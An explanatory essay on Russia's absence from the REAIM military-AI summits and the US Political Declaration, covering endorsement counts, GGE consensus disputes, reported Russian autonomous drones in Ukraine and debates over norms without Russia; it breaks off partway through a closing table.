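# Russia's absence from the REAIM summits and the US Political Declaration on military AI

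## Where states discuss military AI, and why Russia matters there

Since 2023, groups of states have agreed on several non-binding texts about how armed forces should use artificial intelligence (AI). Three came out of the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits, held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. Another is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November. Both initiatives are based on the idea of responsible use, meaning that military AI should be lawful and that people should test it, oversee it and answer for what it does.

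The hosts of the REAIM summits did not invite Russia in 2023 or 2024, and Russia has not endorsed the US Political Declaration on military AI. But it has a seat in the United Nations bodies that discuss the same subject, where it has opposed much of what other states proposed.

### Military AI and autonomous weapons

Military AI is AI that armed forces use for any purpose. When the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states in 2025 what uses they saw for it, they listed intelligence and surveillance, cyber defence, logistics, training, peacekeeping and threat detection, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

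Autonomous weapons are a much narrower subject than military AI. They are usually described as weapons that, once a person has activated them, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Software that scans drone footage and lists possible targets for an officer is military AI but not an autonomous weapon, because the officer still decides whether to attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover that software. Yet many of the states that answered Guterres thought the risks of miscalculation and lost human control were greatest where AI supports decisions to use force, as this software does.

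Diplomats have debated autonomous weapons for more than a decade, but military AI as a whole only since about 2023. Bruun and colleagues report that 73 states gave the UN Secretary-General their views on autonomous weapons in 2024, while 31 did so on military AI a year later. Even autonomous weapons have no agreed definition. Some governments would count only weapons that do all three of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, while others think that requiring a weapon to identify targets makes the category too narrow. Bruun and colleagues interpret this as a dispute about interests, because the definition determines which weapons a future agreement would cover.

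### The expert group in Geneva

The oldest forum is the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or GGE. It meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty that bans or restricts particular types of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Any party to the treaty, including Russia, may take part, and other states and campaign groups may attend. Under its 2018 mandate, the group "shall conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus", which means a decision passes only if no participating state objects. Because a single state can block a text, texts tend to shrink to what the most reluctant government will accept.

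The rule has produced one substantial result, a list of eleven guiding principles. The group drew up ten "possible" principles in 2018. In 2019 it dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh, and the treaty's parties adopted the full list that November. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* reproduces the text. Under these principles, international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, applies fully to these weapons. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States must check whether a new weapon would be illegal before they field it, and must operate such weapons within a responsible chain of human command. Other principles cover hacking, the risk of terrorists acquiring the weapons, and the protection of peaceful uses of the technology.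 The eleventh principle is that human–machine interaction should ensure that any use is lawful but "may take various forms". That phrase leaves open how much control a human must have, which states have disagreed about ever since. Russia and the United States both accepted all eleven principles.

After that the group stalled. In 2019 Russia had been the only state to oppose more meeting days for the next two years, citing the treaty's poor finances. In 2021 the group failed to adopt a substantive report. Boulanin's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* attributes much of the failure to Russia and a handful of other states, particularly India and Cuba. The treaty's review conference that December agreed on little beyond ten more days of talks. Klare's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (2022) names both Russia and the United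 States as states that used consensus to hold off binding limits. The group's next session opened in March 2022, a few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Russian delegation asked for a postponement, arguing that sanctions discriminated against it because some of its experts could not fly directly to Geneva. Delegates spent two of the five days discussing whether and how to meet, until the Brazilian chair made the session informal. Acheson's *We will not weaponise our way out of horror* (2022), written for a campaign group, says that Russia "hijacked" the meeting and that the informal format reduced civil society's access. In July the group adopted a report, but only after most of the chair's draft had been cut, leaving a recommendation to "intensify" the discussion in 2023.

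### The General Assembly and the invited gatherings

In the UN General Assembly, every member state has one vote and none has a veto. Resolutions on weapons go first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security and decides by majority, and then to the full Assembly. Russia can vote against a resolution but cannot block one that most states want. In December 2025, the Assembly voted 167 to 5, with Russia opposed, to hold three days of talks on military AI in Geneva. Assembly resolutions on weapons are recommendations, so a state that loses the vote takes on no new duty. But a majority can still start a process that leads to law. Klare gives the example of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which its supporters took through the Assembly because consensus rules in other forums would have let opponents block it.

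A government can also hold its own conference. The hosts decide whom to invite and what to discuss, and each guest then decides whether to endorse the resulting text. Endorsement declares political support but creates no legal duty, and one guest's refusal does not stop the others from endorsing. The REAIM summits work this way. The hosts can move faster and cover a wider subject than the GGE, but the text represents only the states that endorse it. Russia objects to this. In a working paper of June 2026, the Russian Federation (2026) complained of "formats with limited membership" and called the GGE the best place for substantive work. That preference is obviously partly tactical, since a single Russian objection counts for most in the GGE. But a rule passed by consensus also has the consent of the states that build the weapons, which an invited gathering cannot promise.

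### What a non-binding text can do

Non-binding texts work, when they do, because others expect governments to follow them. Once governments have publicly accepted a standard, other governments, their own parliaments and sometimes their own officers will quote it back to them. As a small example, Russia told the UN in its contribution to the Secretary-General's 2025 report that its legislation "fully provides for" the 2019 guiding principles. Russia opposes new rules, but it still found it worthwhile to claim compliance with these existing principles. The claim is hard to test because Russia named no law and the principles set up no inspection.

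Such texts can also shape national policy. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* describes how the NATO allies agreed on principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, then set up a review board and began work on a certification standard. This is probably the most practical way for a voluntary text to affect actual weapons, since a certification standard specifies what engineers should test, but it depends on a government wanting to implement the text.

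Third, and more slowly, wording that states have accepted as policy can become the draft of a later treaty, or at least narrow the debate about one. France and Germany had a similar idea in the GGE in 2019, when they proposed a political declaration that might lead to a code of conduct. Other governments wanted to negotiate a treaty immediately, and campaigners commonly worry that a voluntary text will replace the law it was supposed to prepare for.

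The REAIM texts and the US Political Declaration do not oblige states that stayed away to do anything. No court can enforce an endorsement, and a government can withdraw one without breaking any law.

### Three meanings of absence

When people say Russia is "absent" from the rules on military AI, they may mean any of three things, each of which requires different evidence.

The hosts chose not to invite Russia. Their decision shows what they thought of Russia, or how they expected its presence to affect the meeting, but it does not show that Russia refused anything. Russia might well have refused if asked, but the evidence for that has to come from what Russian officials said and did elsewhere.

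A state that doesn't endorse an open text has chosen not to, although its reason may be far from obvious. It can decline because it finds the commitments too strong or too weak, or because it dislikes the sponsor. Just Security notes that India, Brazil and South Africa attended the first REAIM summit but did not endorse its outcome. South Africa was at the time among the states that wanted a complete ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

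A state that votes against a resolution, unlike one that stays away, takes part in the process and puts its opposition on record. Even so, the vote is weak evidence that the government rejects every idea in the resolution. The United States joined Russia in voting against the December 2025 resolution on military AI, two years after revising its own Declaration on responsible use. In the GGE, a state's objection also blocks the decision, which its vote in the Assembly cannot do.

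### Why Russia's position matters

Russia matters partly because it is one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, any of which could veto a resolution on AI. The Council has debated AI several times, most recently at a high-level meeting that South Korea convened in September 2025, but it has not tried to reach decisions.

Russia also has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. Guterres has urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, will make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and an agreement without Russia would not cover a large part of the danger. The Kremlin has announced that its state armaments programme for 2027–2036 will make wide use of AI, with strategic nuclear forces among its top priorities, according to TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems*. The announcement did not link the two, and it is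 not evidence that Russia intends to let software make launch decisions.

The more immediate reason is the war in Ukraine, where Russia already uses weapons of the kind the GGE has been trying to define. One is the V2U, a loitering munition, which is a drone that flies to an area, searches for a target and destroys itself in hitting it. Its first known use in combat was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), which relied on Ukrainian military intelligence. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, judged in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. They based this on intercepted V2Us that Ukrainian technicians took apart,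 finding a computer powerful enough to recognise targets but no communication parts through which an operator could steer. The drones also appeared to choose targets independently and to fly in groups, using painted markings to keep track of each other.

The other is a version of the Molniya, a cheap drone that Russia produces in large numbers. On July 6, 2026, one of these struck a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The exiled Russian news outlet Meduza, in *NYT* (2026), summarised evidence The New York Times had gathered from Ukrainian officials and forensic investigators. The attack involved about six drones, which had cameras but no antennas and were not transmitting radio signals. Inside, investigators found Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars, with terrain images and code that, they said, showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to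 attack. On this account, an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a gas station, and the drone then picks out the propane tanks by itself.

Nearly all of this information comes from one side in the war. The reporters photographed the computers in two other drones from the attack, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. It is also unclear whether the strike was the first of its kind. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) suggests that it may have been, but CSIS had already written about civilian casualties from the V2U. Ukraine is also testing weapons that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. Whichever weapon came first, both armies are moving the last targeting decision from the operator to the machine.

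Russia has got this far without leading in AI research. CSIS describes a strategy of adapting freely available American, European and Chinese models to narrow military tasks, and found that more than half of the AI-related components in the Russian drones it examined came from companies headquartered in the United States. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) points out that the minicomputer in the Molniya drone is not on sale in Russia but is available through resale markets. If export controls cannot keep such parts out of drones, rules about how armies may use those drones become more important.

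In 2022 Russia adopted its own policy document, which it calls a "concept", on how its armed forces develop and use weapons that contain AI. Russia cited the concept in its contribution to the 2025 report as part of its case that it takes the laws of war seriously, but gave only the title. It gave more detail on human control, writing that an operator or a higher-level control system should be able to intervene and shut such a weapon down. A Molniya with no antenna could not receive that order after launch. But in the same contribution, Russia also counts limits on target types, area and duration as forms of control, and leaves each state to choose among them. Under that definition, a drone with a programmed destination and a fixed list of targets might count as being under human control.

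## The REAIM summits in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits and have been involved in all three. Each summit combined public panels for researchers, companies and campaigners with a closed meeting of governments. Support for the outcome texts was highest in Seoul, but among the five permanent members of the Security Council it has fallen with each summit.

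| Summit | States attending | States endorsing | Permanent Council members endorsing | Did the hosts invite Russia? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | 80 | 57 at first | China, France, UK, US | No |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 96 | 61 | France, UK, US | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 85 | 45 | France, UK | Unknown |

### The Hague, February 2023

The Dutch government presented its plan for the summit at the UN General Assembly in 2022 and then consulted governments region by region. A week before the summit opened on February 15, 2023, the news agency AFP reported in *Killer AI?* (2023) that the organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. They had invited China, which Dutch officials described as a key player in technology and AI.

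AFP gave the reason for Russia's exclusion without attributing it to an official. Among the hosts, the Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, came closest to explaining it. He told journalists before the summit that AI was already in use in Russia's war against Ukraine. In his opening address, according to AFP's *Dutch forum takes aim at 'worrying' AI uses in war* (2023), he added that "Russia is violating humanitarian law in the most brutal way". He presumably thought that such a state did not belong at a meeting about using AI lawfully, but neither report quotes him saying so.

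AFP had expected about 50 countries, but Just Security reported that 80 joined the government roundtable, many represented by ministers. Ukraine did not attend, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. Just Security counted 57 states that endorsed the Call to Action, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, while Reuters counted more than 60. About twenty of the governments present had not signed by the end of the summit, and Courthouse News could not immediately establish why.

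Russia did not endorse the Call to Action. Some online accounts list it among the states that did, but Just Security's count rules this out. Russia could in principle have endorsed the text without attending the summit, because the last of the text's 25 points invites "all stakeholders worldwide" to join. There is no sign that Russia tried, or that the hosts would have welcomed its endorsement.

The REAIM (2023) text is cautious and contains no bans or deadlines. Governments committed to work to keep humans "responsible and accountable for decisions when using AI in the military domain". They called for safeguards and human oversight that account for the limits on people's time and capacities, and for training so that soldiers understand what a system can and cannot do. They also acknowledged that armies may fall behind their rivals if they adopt AI too slowly, and may cause unintended harm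 if they adopt it without enough testing. Beyond that, they mostly encouraged each other to write national strategies, fund research and exchange good practice.

Human rights experts told Reuters that the governments had failed to deal with AI-guided drones or with the risk that AI could escalate a conflict. In *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, Teeratanabodee (2023) objected that the wording treated logistics software and "killer robots" alike, though they need different rules. She added that governments had praised the involvement of companies and civil society but had drafted the text without them. She suggested that each state should have promised a national roadmap, so that progress could be reviewed at the next summit.

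This vagueness probably made the text easier for China to accept. It might have done the same for Russia, since the Call goes no further on human responsibility than the guiding principles Russia accepted in Geneva in 2019.

### Seoul, September 2024

South Korea held the second summit on September 9 and 10, 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. In August its Ministry of Foreign Affairs had briefed diplomats from around 90 countries on the preparations, according to the ministry's *Briefing Held for Diplomatic Corps in Korea* (2024). The ministry later counted 1,952 participants from 96 countries, the Korea Herald reported on the news portal Daum in *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). Sixty-one states endorsed the Blueprint for Action. About 30 other governments attended without endorsing it, according to DW's *China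 opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024). That makes roughly 90 governments in all, so some of the 96 countries may have had no government delegation there.

The hosts again did not invite Russia. DW gave the invasion of Ukraine as the reason, as did the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada in *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024). The Korea Times, in *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024), wrote only that the decision came "amid international condemnation" of the invasion. None of the three quotes a South Korean official on the decision. Seoul co-hosted the first summit and may have kept the same guest list, though this is a guess.

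Russia did not attend the Seoul summit, although another mistaken account says it went and refused to sign. That account fits China, which sent a government delegation, took part in the ministerial meeting and then declined to endorse the Blueprint. India and Israel also attended without endorsing it.

The Blueprint's 20 clauses cover AI's effect on international peace and security, responsible use in practice, and future governance. The document is more specific than the Call to Action. Governments agreed that humans should stay appropriately involved in developing and using military AI, including through "human judgment and control over the use of force". They wanted to prevent AI from helping states or terrorist groups acquire weapons of mass destruction. They also called it crucial to keep human control over every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons.

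China seems to have withheld its support because of that last clause. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* identifies it as China's main objection. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada instead reports a suspicion that Beijing wanted to avoid constraints in its military competition with the United States, and adds that China prefers frameworks led by the UN. These explanations are compatible, but the nuclear clause better accounts for the change since 2023, because China was already competing with the United States when it endorsed the Call to Action, which does not mention nuclear weapons. Other nuclear powers still endorsed the Blueprint, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan. So did Ukraine, which had missed the first summit.

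At the summit, Kenya's defence minister, Soipan Tuya, announced that Kenya, the Netherlands and South Korea would lead work on the first UN resolution on responsible military AI. The General Assembly adopted that resolution in 2024 and a second one in 2025. This moved the subject to a forum where Russia has a vote and the summit hosts do not decide who takes part. Just Security describes the Assembly's growing role as a response to criticism that processes outside it did not involve all states enough.

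### The Global Commission and its report

At the first summit, Hoekstra had announced a Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, a group of experts with a two-year mandate from the Dutch government to work out in more detail what responsible use requires. In September 2025 it published *Responsible by Design*, with recommendations for states, armed forces and industry.

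*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, summarises the three principles on which the commission built its report. The first is that international law applies to military AI. The second is that developers should design and test systems methodically, from first plans to retirement. The third is that the people who build and use these systems should have enough information to exercise real judgement.

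At the third summit, governments took up two of the commission's five core recommendations. One was to tie military AI to international law and ethical principles, and the other was to adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility at every stage of a system's life. They left out a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts, which RSIS attributes to the cost of maintaining new institutions. They also left out the most ambitious proposal, a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. RSIS did not find this surprising. Every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear risks.

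### A Coruña, February 2026

The organisers had planned the third summit for the second half of 2025, but it took place on February 4 and 5, 2026. Spain's foreign and defence ministries hosted it, with help from the Netherlands and South Korea. This summit aimed to turn principles into practice, and the Pathways to Action, published by REAIM, reads much more like a checklist than the earlier texts.

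The text says states should review whether AI-enabled weapons would be legal and test systems for their intended uses. They should keep records that let investigators reconstruct incidents, and consider naming a senior official, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer", to coordinate the work. Software that advises commanders should "support, not replace" human judgement. The text also proposes voluntary exchanges of policies, visits to research centres and joint exercises between states. It suggests "crisis-communication arrangements", meaning agreed ways for governments to contact each other before an incident escalates.

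Eighty-five states attended, and 35 of them endorsed the text on the day. RSIS counted 40 three weeks later. The list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) has since reached 45, including Austria, which had not endorsed the Call to Action in 2023. Neither the United States nor China is on it. The Pathways text leaves out nuclear weapons, the subject that reportedly put China off in Seoul, but China still did not endorse it.

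The American refusal was less surprising. The Trump administration had already voted against the second UN resolution on military AI, and Just Security predicted before the summit that the United States would do little to drive the discussions. RSIS also thinks the process lost momentum because of the delay, and it mentions worsening relations between Washington and Europe.

No published source appears to say whether Spain invited Russia. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs states in its *FAQS* that it invited ministerial delegations from 160 countries, but does not name them. The UN has 193 members, so Spain could have left Russia out, but the number alone does not show whether it did. Just Security's preview mentioned "the absence of Russia" without explaining it. Spain may have followed the earlier hosts in not inviting Russia, or Moscow may have declined an invitation. Russia's absence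 from the list of endorsers does not settle the question, because 40 of the states that attended are also missing from the list, assuming all the endorsers attended.

### Inviting China but not Russia

The case for excluding Russia rests mainly on its conduct. REAIM asks governments to declare that they will use military AI lawfully, and such a declaration has little credibility from a government whose army is breaking the same law in a war it started. Russia might also have used an endorsement as evidence of its good behaviour, as it already does with the 2019 guiding principles. The hosts also had to consider Ukraine, which endorsed the 2024 and 2026 texts and might not have wanted to attend a ministerial meeting with Russia, though no Ukrainian official seems to have said so.

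The hosts did not apply this standard to everyone. Israel attended the Seoul summit while it was fighting in Gaza, so neither being at war nor facing accusations about how it fought was enough to keep a state out. The hosts could reply that Russia had invaded a neighbour and that most of the world had condemned the invasion. That is a real difference, but it has more to do with Russia's decision to go to war than with its use of AI.

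The other argument for leaving Russia out is that agreement is easier without it, and there is good evidence for this from Geneva. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia blocked the agenda at the start of a November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and refused to accept the word "negotiate" at the end. But REAIM has no consensus rule, so Russia could not have blocked the result, just as China could not in Seoul. Russia could still have used up time or pressed for weaker wording during the drafting, which is a reason to keep it away from the draft.

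Inviting China was also useful even when it declined to endorse a text. In Seoul, other governments learned roughly what China would accept, and they could test this by leaving out the nuclear clause. They have no comparable information from Russia about these texts.

The reason the Dutch gave for inviting China does not fully explain why they left Russia out. Russia is well behind China as a developer of AI, so by that test it was a less important guest. But Hoekstra himself pointed out that AI was already in use in Russia's war, and armies that use AI in combat are clearly relevant to a summit on military AI. The Dutch seem to have judged China by its technology and Russia by its behaviour. This is defensible as diplomacy. It is harder to square with the promise in the Call to Action to continue the dialogue in an "inclusive manner", although in context "inclusive" mostly refers to companies,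 researchers and developing countries.

On balance, Russia's conduct was a respectable reason not to invite it in 2023, when the invasion was less than a year old and the hosts mainly wanted a first statement of principle. It is a weaker reason to exclude Russia from some of what governments proposed in A Coruña. Friendly states can compare testing methods without Russia, but crisis communication is most valuable between states that might fight each other, and European governments cannot arrange it with Moscow by talking among themselves. They may not need a REAIM summit to do so, since they could approach Russia directly or through the UN.

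Kenya will have to decide whom to invite to the fourth summit, in Nairobi in April 2027. Harjani (2026), in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*, suggests that Kenya should put less effort into another outcome text and set up working groups to write guidelines on specific problems. These groups would create a stronger security reason for keeping Russia out than any that applied to a ministerial roundtable, because a government that joined a working group on testing could learn a good deal about how other armies find faults in their systems.

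## The US Political Declaration and the argument over norms without Russia

The United States launched its Political Declaration in The Hague on February 16, 2023, as the first REAIM summit was ending. Unlike the summit, the Declaration was open to any government, but Russia did not join it. Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told the summit that "we invite all states to join us", according to Reuters (2023). She repeated the offer online, welcoming "any country that is interested", according to DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*.

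*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note from the American Society of International Law, traces the Declaration to the ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted for its own AI in 2020 and to similar NATO principles from 2021. A government that endorsed the Declaration was therefore accepting standards that the US military had already set for itself, which made the text easy for Washington and its allies to support but awkward for their rivals.

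### From twelve guidelines to ten measures

The February version had twelve guidelines, and for more than eight months only the United States publicly supported it. American diplomats negotiated the wording with other governments, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first endorsers in London on November 1, 2023. The revised Political Declaration has ten measures.

Under these measures, states should make their armed forces adopt the principles, use legal reviews or similar steps to keep military AI within international law, and have senior officials oversee the systems whose failure would matter most. They should reduce unintended bias, train the people who use or approve AI, give each system a well-defined purpose and test it throughout its life. They should also build in safeguards, such as a way to deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly. All this applies to payroll software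 as well as weapons, according to *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023). Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the declaration.

Endorsers also pledge to announce their commitment, release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out, and keep talking to each other and to other states. The Declaration sets no deadlines and requires no inspections.

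In February the United States had proposed that states keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that sentence was later dropped. Zachary Kallenborn, a weapons analyst at George Mason University who attended the launch, thought the proposal was important because he considered nuclear weapons "easily the highest risk" from autonomy, according to *US launches artificial intelligence military use initiative* (Corder, 2023). *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) explains that the sentence was removed because many of the governments about to sign thought that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would make them seem legitimate. The change was therefore a concession to the states that joined and had nothing to do with Russia.

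Depp regards the other changes as either improvements or trivial. Some clearly are improvements. The November text adds a reference to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and developers' methods must now be "transparent to" defence staff as well as auditable by them. But the negotiators also loosened some of the wording. The February text called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in developing and using military AI. The negotiators removed that phrase, although the measure on training still refers to users' judgement. States were originally to design their systems so that people could shut them down, but the November text gives this only as an example of a suitable safeguard. The negotiators also moved the guideline on further talks into the endorsers' pledges and removed its reference to exports of military AI.

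Under the US Political Declaration, developers' methods must be open to audit by a state's own "relevant defense personnel", but Steene and Jenks explain that the measure gives outsiders no right to inspect them. Other governments could not tell whether an endorser was following all ten measures or ignoring most of them.

### The endorsers

Steene and Jenks count 32 states in Harris's announcement and Depp counts 31, probably because only one of the totals includes the United States. On November 13 the U.S. State Department (2023) named 45 states that had joined the declaration. The total, including the United States, was 47 later that month, according to a Pentagon article on the website of Joint Base San Antonio. It reached 51 in January 2024, 53 in March and 54 by April, and may have grown since.

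US officials often pointed out that the endorsing states were not just the usual allies. Breaking Defense's *40-plus countries convening next week to thrash out ‘responsible AI’* (2024) made the same point, listing Singapore, Bahrain, Libya, Malawi and Ukraine among them. Armenia, then a member of a Russian-led military alliance, was among the first 45 endorsers. But only three of the world's nine nuclear-armed states had joined: the United States, the United Kingdom and France. Russia, China, India, Israel and Brazil had not joined.

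The endorsers first met on March 19 and 20, 2024, at the University of Maryland. *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024), published by the university's security studies centre, CISSM, reports that 161 representatives from 60 countries took part, some of them online. Fourteen states came as observers. Mallory Stewart, then the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, said in an interview that the endorsers had set up three working groups (Kimball and Giacomo, *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*, 2024). The United States and Bahrain led one on assurance, meaning technical ways to establish that a system is reliable. Portugal and Canada led one on accountability, and Austria chaired the third. Austria was also campaigning at the UN for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, so its diplomats evidently did not think that a voluntary text ruled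 out a treaty.

### What US officials said about Russia

US officials said very little about Russia's absence. DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration* (2024) reports that Michael Horowitz, a senior Pentagon official, acknowledged in January 2024 that Russia and China were not taking part. He also described planned talks about AI with China, but the article mentions no such plan for Russia.

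Two months later, a senior State Department official came closer to explaining to Breaking Defense why Washington went ahead without the absent powers. The official said disagreements over autonomous weapons would continue in the GGE but should not stop governments from making "progress where we can" elsewhere, and denied that Washington was trying to bypass the UN.

There seems to be no public record of the United States approaching Russia directly about the Declaration. It invited "all states" to join, but it won over many of them by sending diplomats to negotiate. A direct approach to Russia would probably have failed, because Russia would not even discuss a new nuclear treaty. Stewart described how the United States had sent Russia a diplomatic note in September 2023 with ideas for replacing New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals. Russia rejected it three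 months later, citing American support for Ukraine.

The United States publicly asked Russia to promise that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. At a briefing on May 2, 2024, Paul Dean, Stewart's deputy, recalled that the United States, the United Kingdom and France had made this promise, and said, "We would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation" (U.S. State Department, *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean*, 2024). Negotiators had taken the promise out of the Declaration, and Washington was now pursuing it among the five permanent members of the Security Council. Depp had recommended this approach a few weeks earlier, though he expected Russia to resist.

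In November 2024 President Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia followed, possibly in response, with a May 2026 report to a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the report's assurance that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons". This is vaguer than the three Western governments' promise, because a "decisive role" for humans need not mean human control over every critical step, including the warnings and advice that reach a leader before a decision. But it is a public commitment on the same subject, and Russia made it without joining any US-led initiative.

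### The Declaration under the Trump administration

Donald Trump's administration appears to have said nothing in public about the Declaration since taking office in January 2025, either to reaffirm it or to withdraw from it, so its position has to be inferred from its statements on related subjects.

In its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for the First Committee that October, the US administration claimed to set the "global gold standard for responsible military use of AI". It kept the Biden administration's phrase but rejected "global governance" of the technology. In its *Explanation of vote* against that autumn's resolution on military AI, it welcomed "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN". The Declaration is that kind of engagement, but when the administration listed its achievements, it mentioned the Pentagon's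 autonomous weapons policy and ethical principles and left out the Declaration, which is based on them.

Its actions since then suggest little interest. In June 2026 the United States stayed away from the UN's three-day exchange on military AI in Geneva, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The same month Trump signed a memorandum that told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revoked some of Biden's restrictions, as described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. In July Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, said that diplomacy to promote the Declaration had "stalled". None of this cancels the American endorsement, and the Declaration still has its endorsers. But it is probably best described as dormant, because the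 government that used to convene them has stopped promoting it.

### The case against norms without Russia

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, made the basic objection when the endorsers first met. He told Fox News that the State Department's effort was commendable but that the group was a "hodgepodge of nations" sharing information. The countries whose military AI "should worry us the most are not present", he added, in remarks that also appear in The Blaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*. Montgomery did not name those countries, but he almost certainly meant to include Russia. Few critics seem to have made the argument about Russia alone, and they usually mention it together with China, which has far more AI to restrain.

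Part of Montgomery's objection is that the rules will change nobody's conduct, because only governments that already test their weapons and train their officers will sign. Depp supports the Declaration but accepts much of this, writing that talking only to those who already agree "is simply writing down an existing norm". He proposes recruiting undecided governments in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia, but sees a role for Russia mainly in talks on nuclear weapons.

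Another worry is that states that show restraint give an advantage to those that don't. At the A Coruña summit in February 2026, Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, two players would both do better if both held back, but each does better by not holding back, whatever the other does. An army that delays a weapon for safety's sake might lose ground to one that does not. RBC-Ukraine's *US and China refuse to sign declaration on military use of AI* quotes Brekelmans, whose government still endorsed the summit's text, as saying that "Russia and China are moving very fast".

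The Declaration is also far from universal, with 54 endorsers compared with the UN's 193 members. Dean said the United States wanted it to reflect "a genuine international consensus" and noted that every UN regional group had members on the list, which is a fair answer to the complaint that it is a Western club. But the absence of Russia, China and India matters more than the number of endorsers. If Russia fields a weapon that falls short of the ten measures, it can truthfully say that it never accepted them.

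### The case for starting with the willing

At the Seoul summit in 2024, Brekelmans said that governments had to be realistic because the whole world would never be on board. The GGE's experience with consensus supports his view. Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, argued at the same summit for moving in small steps because many governments might refuse to take part if others asked for too much too soon.

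Stewart saw voluntary norms as a possible route to law. She compared them to the American campaign against tests in which a missile fired from the ground destroys a satellite. Thirty-seven countries had made national commitments not to carry out such tests, and 155 had supported a UN resolution on the subject. She hoped that agreement on one clearly harmful act would eventually make a treaty possible.

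The comparison also exposes a weakness in the Declaration. Stewart stressed that anyone watching can see a missile rise from the ground and create debris, so a norm against satellite tests can embarrass even a country that never accepted it. It is much harder to tell from outside a defence ministry whether it has trained its officers about automation bias. Most of the ten measures could embarrass Russia only after something went wrong, and investigators would still have to work out whether the cause was poor testing, a bad order or a deliberate choice.

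Endorsers would also have to be willing to criticise. The interviewers asked Stewart about reports that Israel, another state outside the Declaration, was using an AI system called Lavender to identify targets in Gaza with little human review. She agreed that countries should prevent automation bias but would not comment on Lavender. The United States could more easily have criticised Russia than a close partner. But if endorsers apply a norm only to their adversaries, other governments will reasonably treat it as a tool for putting diplomatic pressure on rivals.

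### Which measures depend on Russia

The strongest argument for going ahead with norms without Russia is that an army benefits from being careful even if its rivals are not. How far that is true depends on the measure, so the table sorts the ten measures by whether a state would want to follow them if Russia never did.

| Measure | Why a state might want it anyway | Does its value depend on Russia? |
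|---|---|---|
| A. Adopt the principles | Gives its forces a common standard | No |
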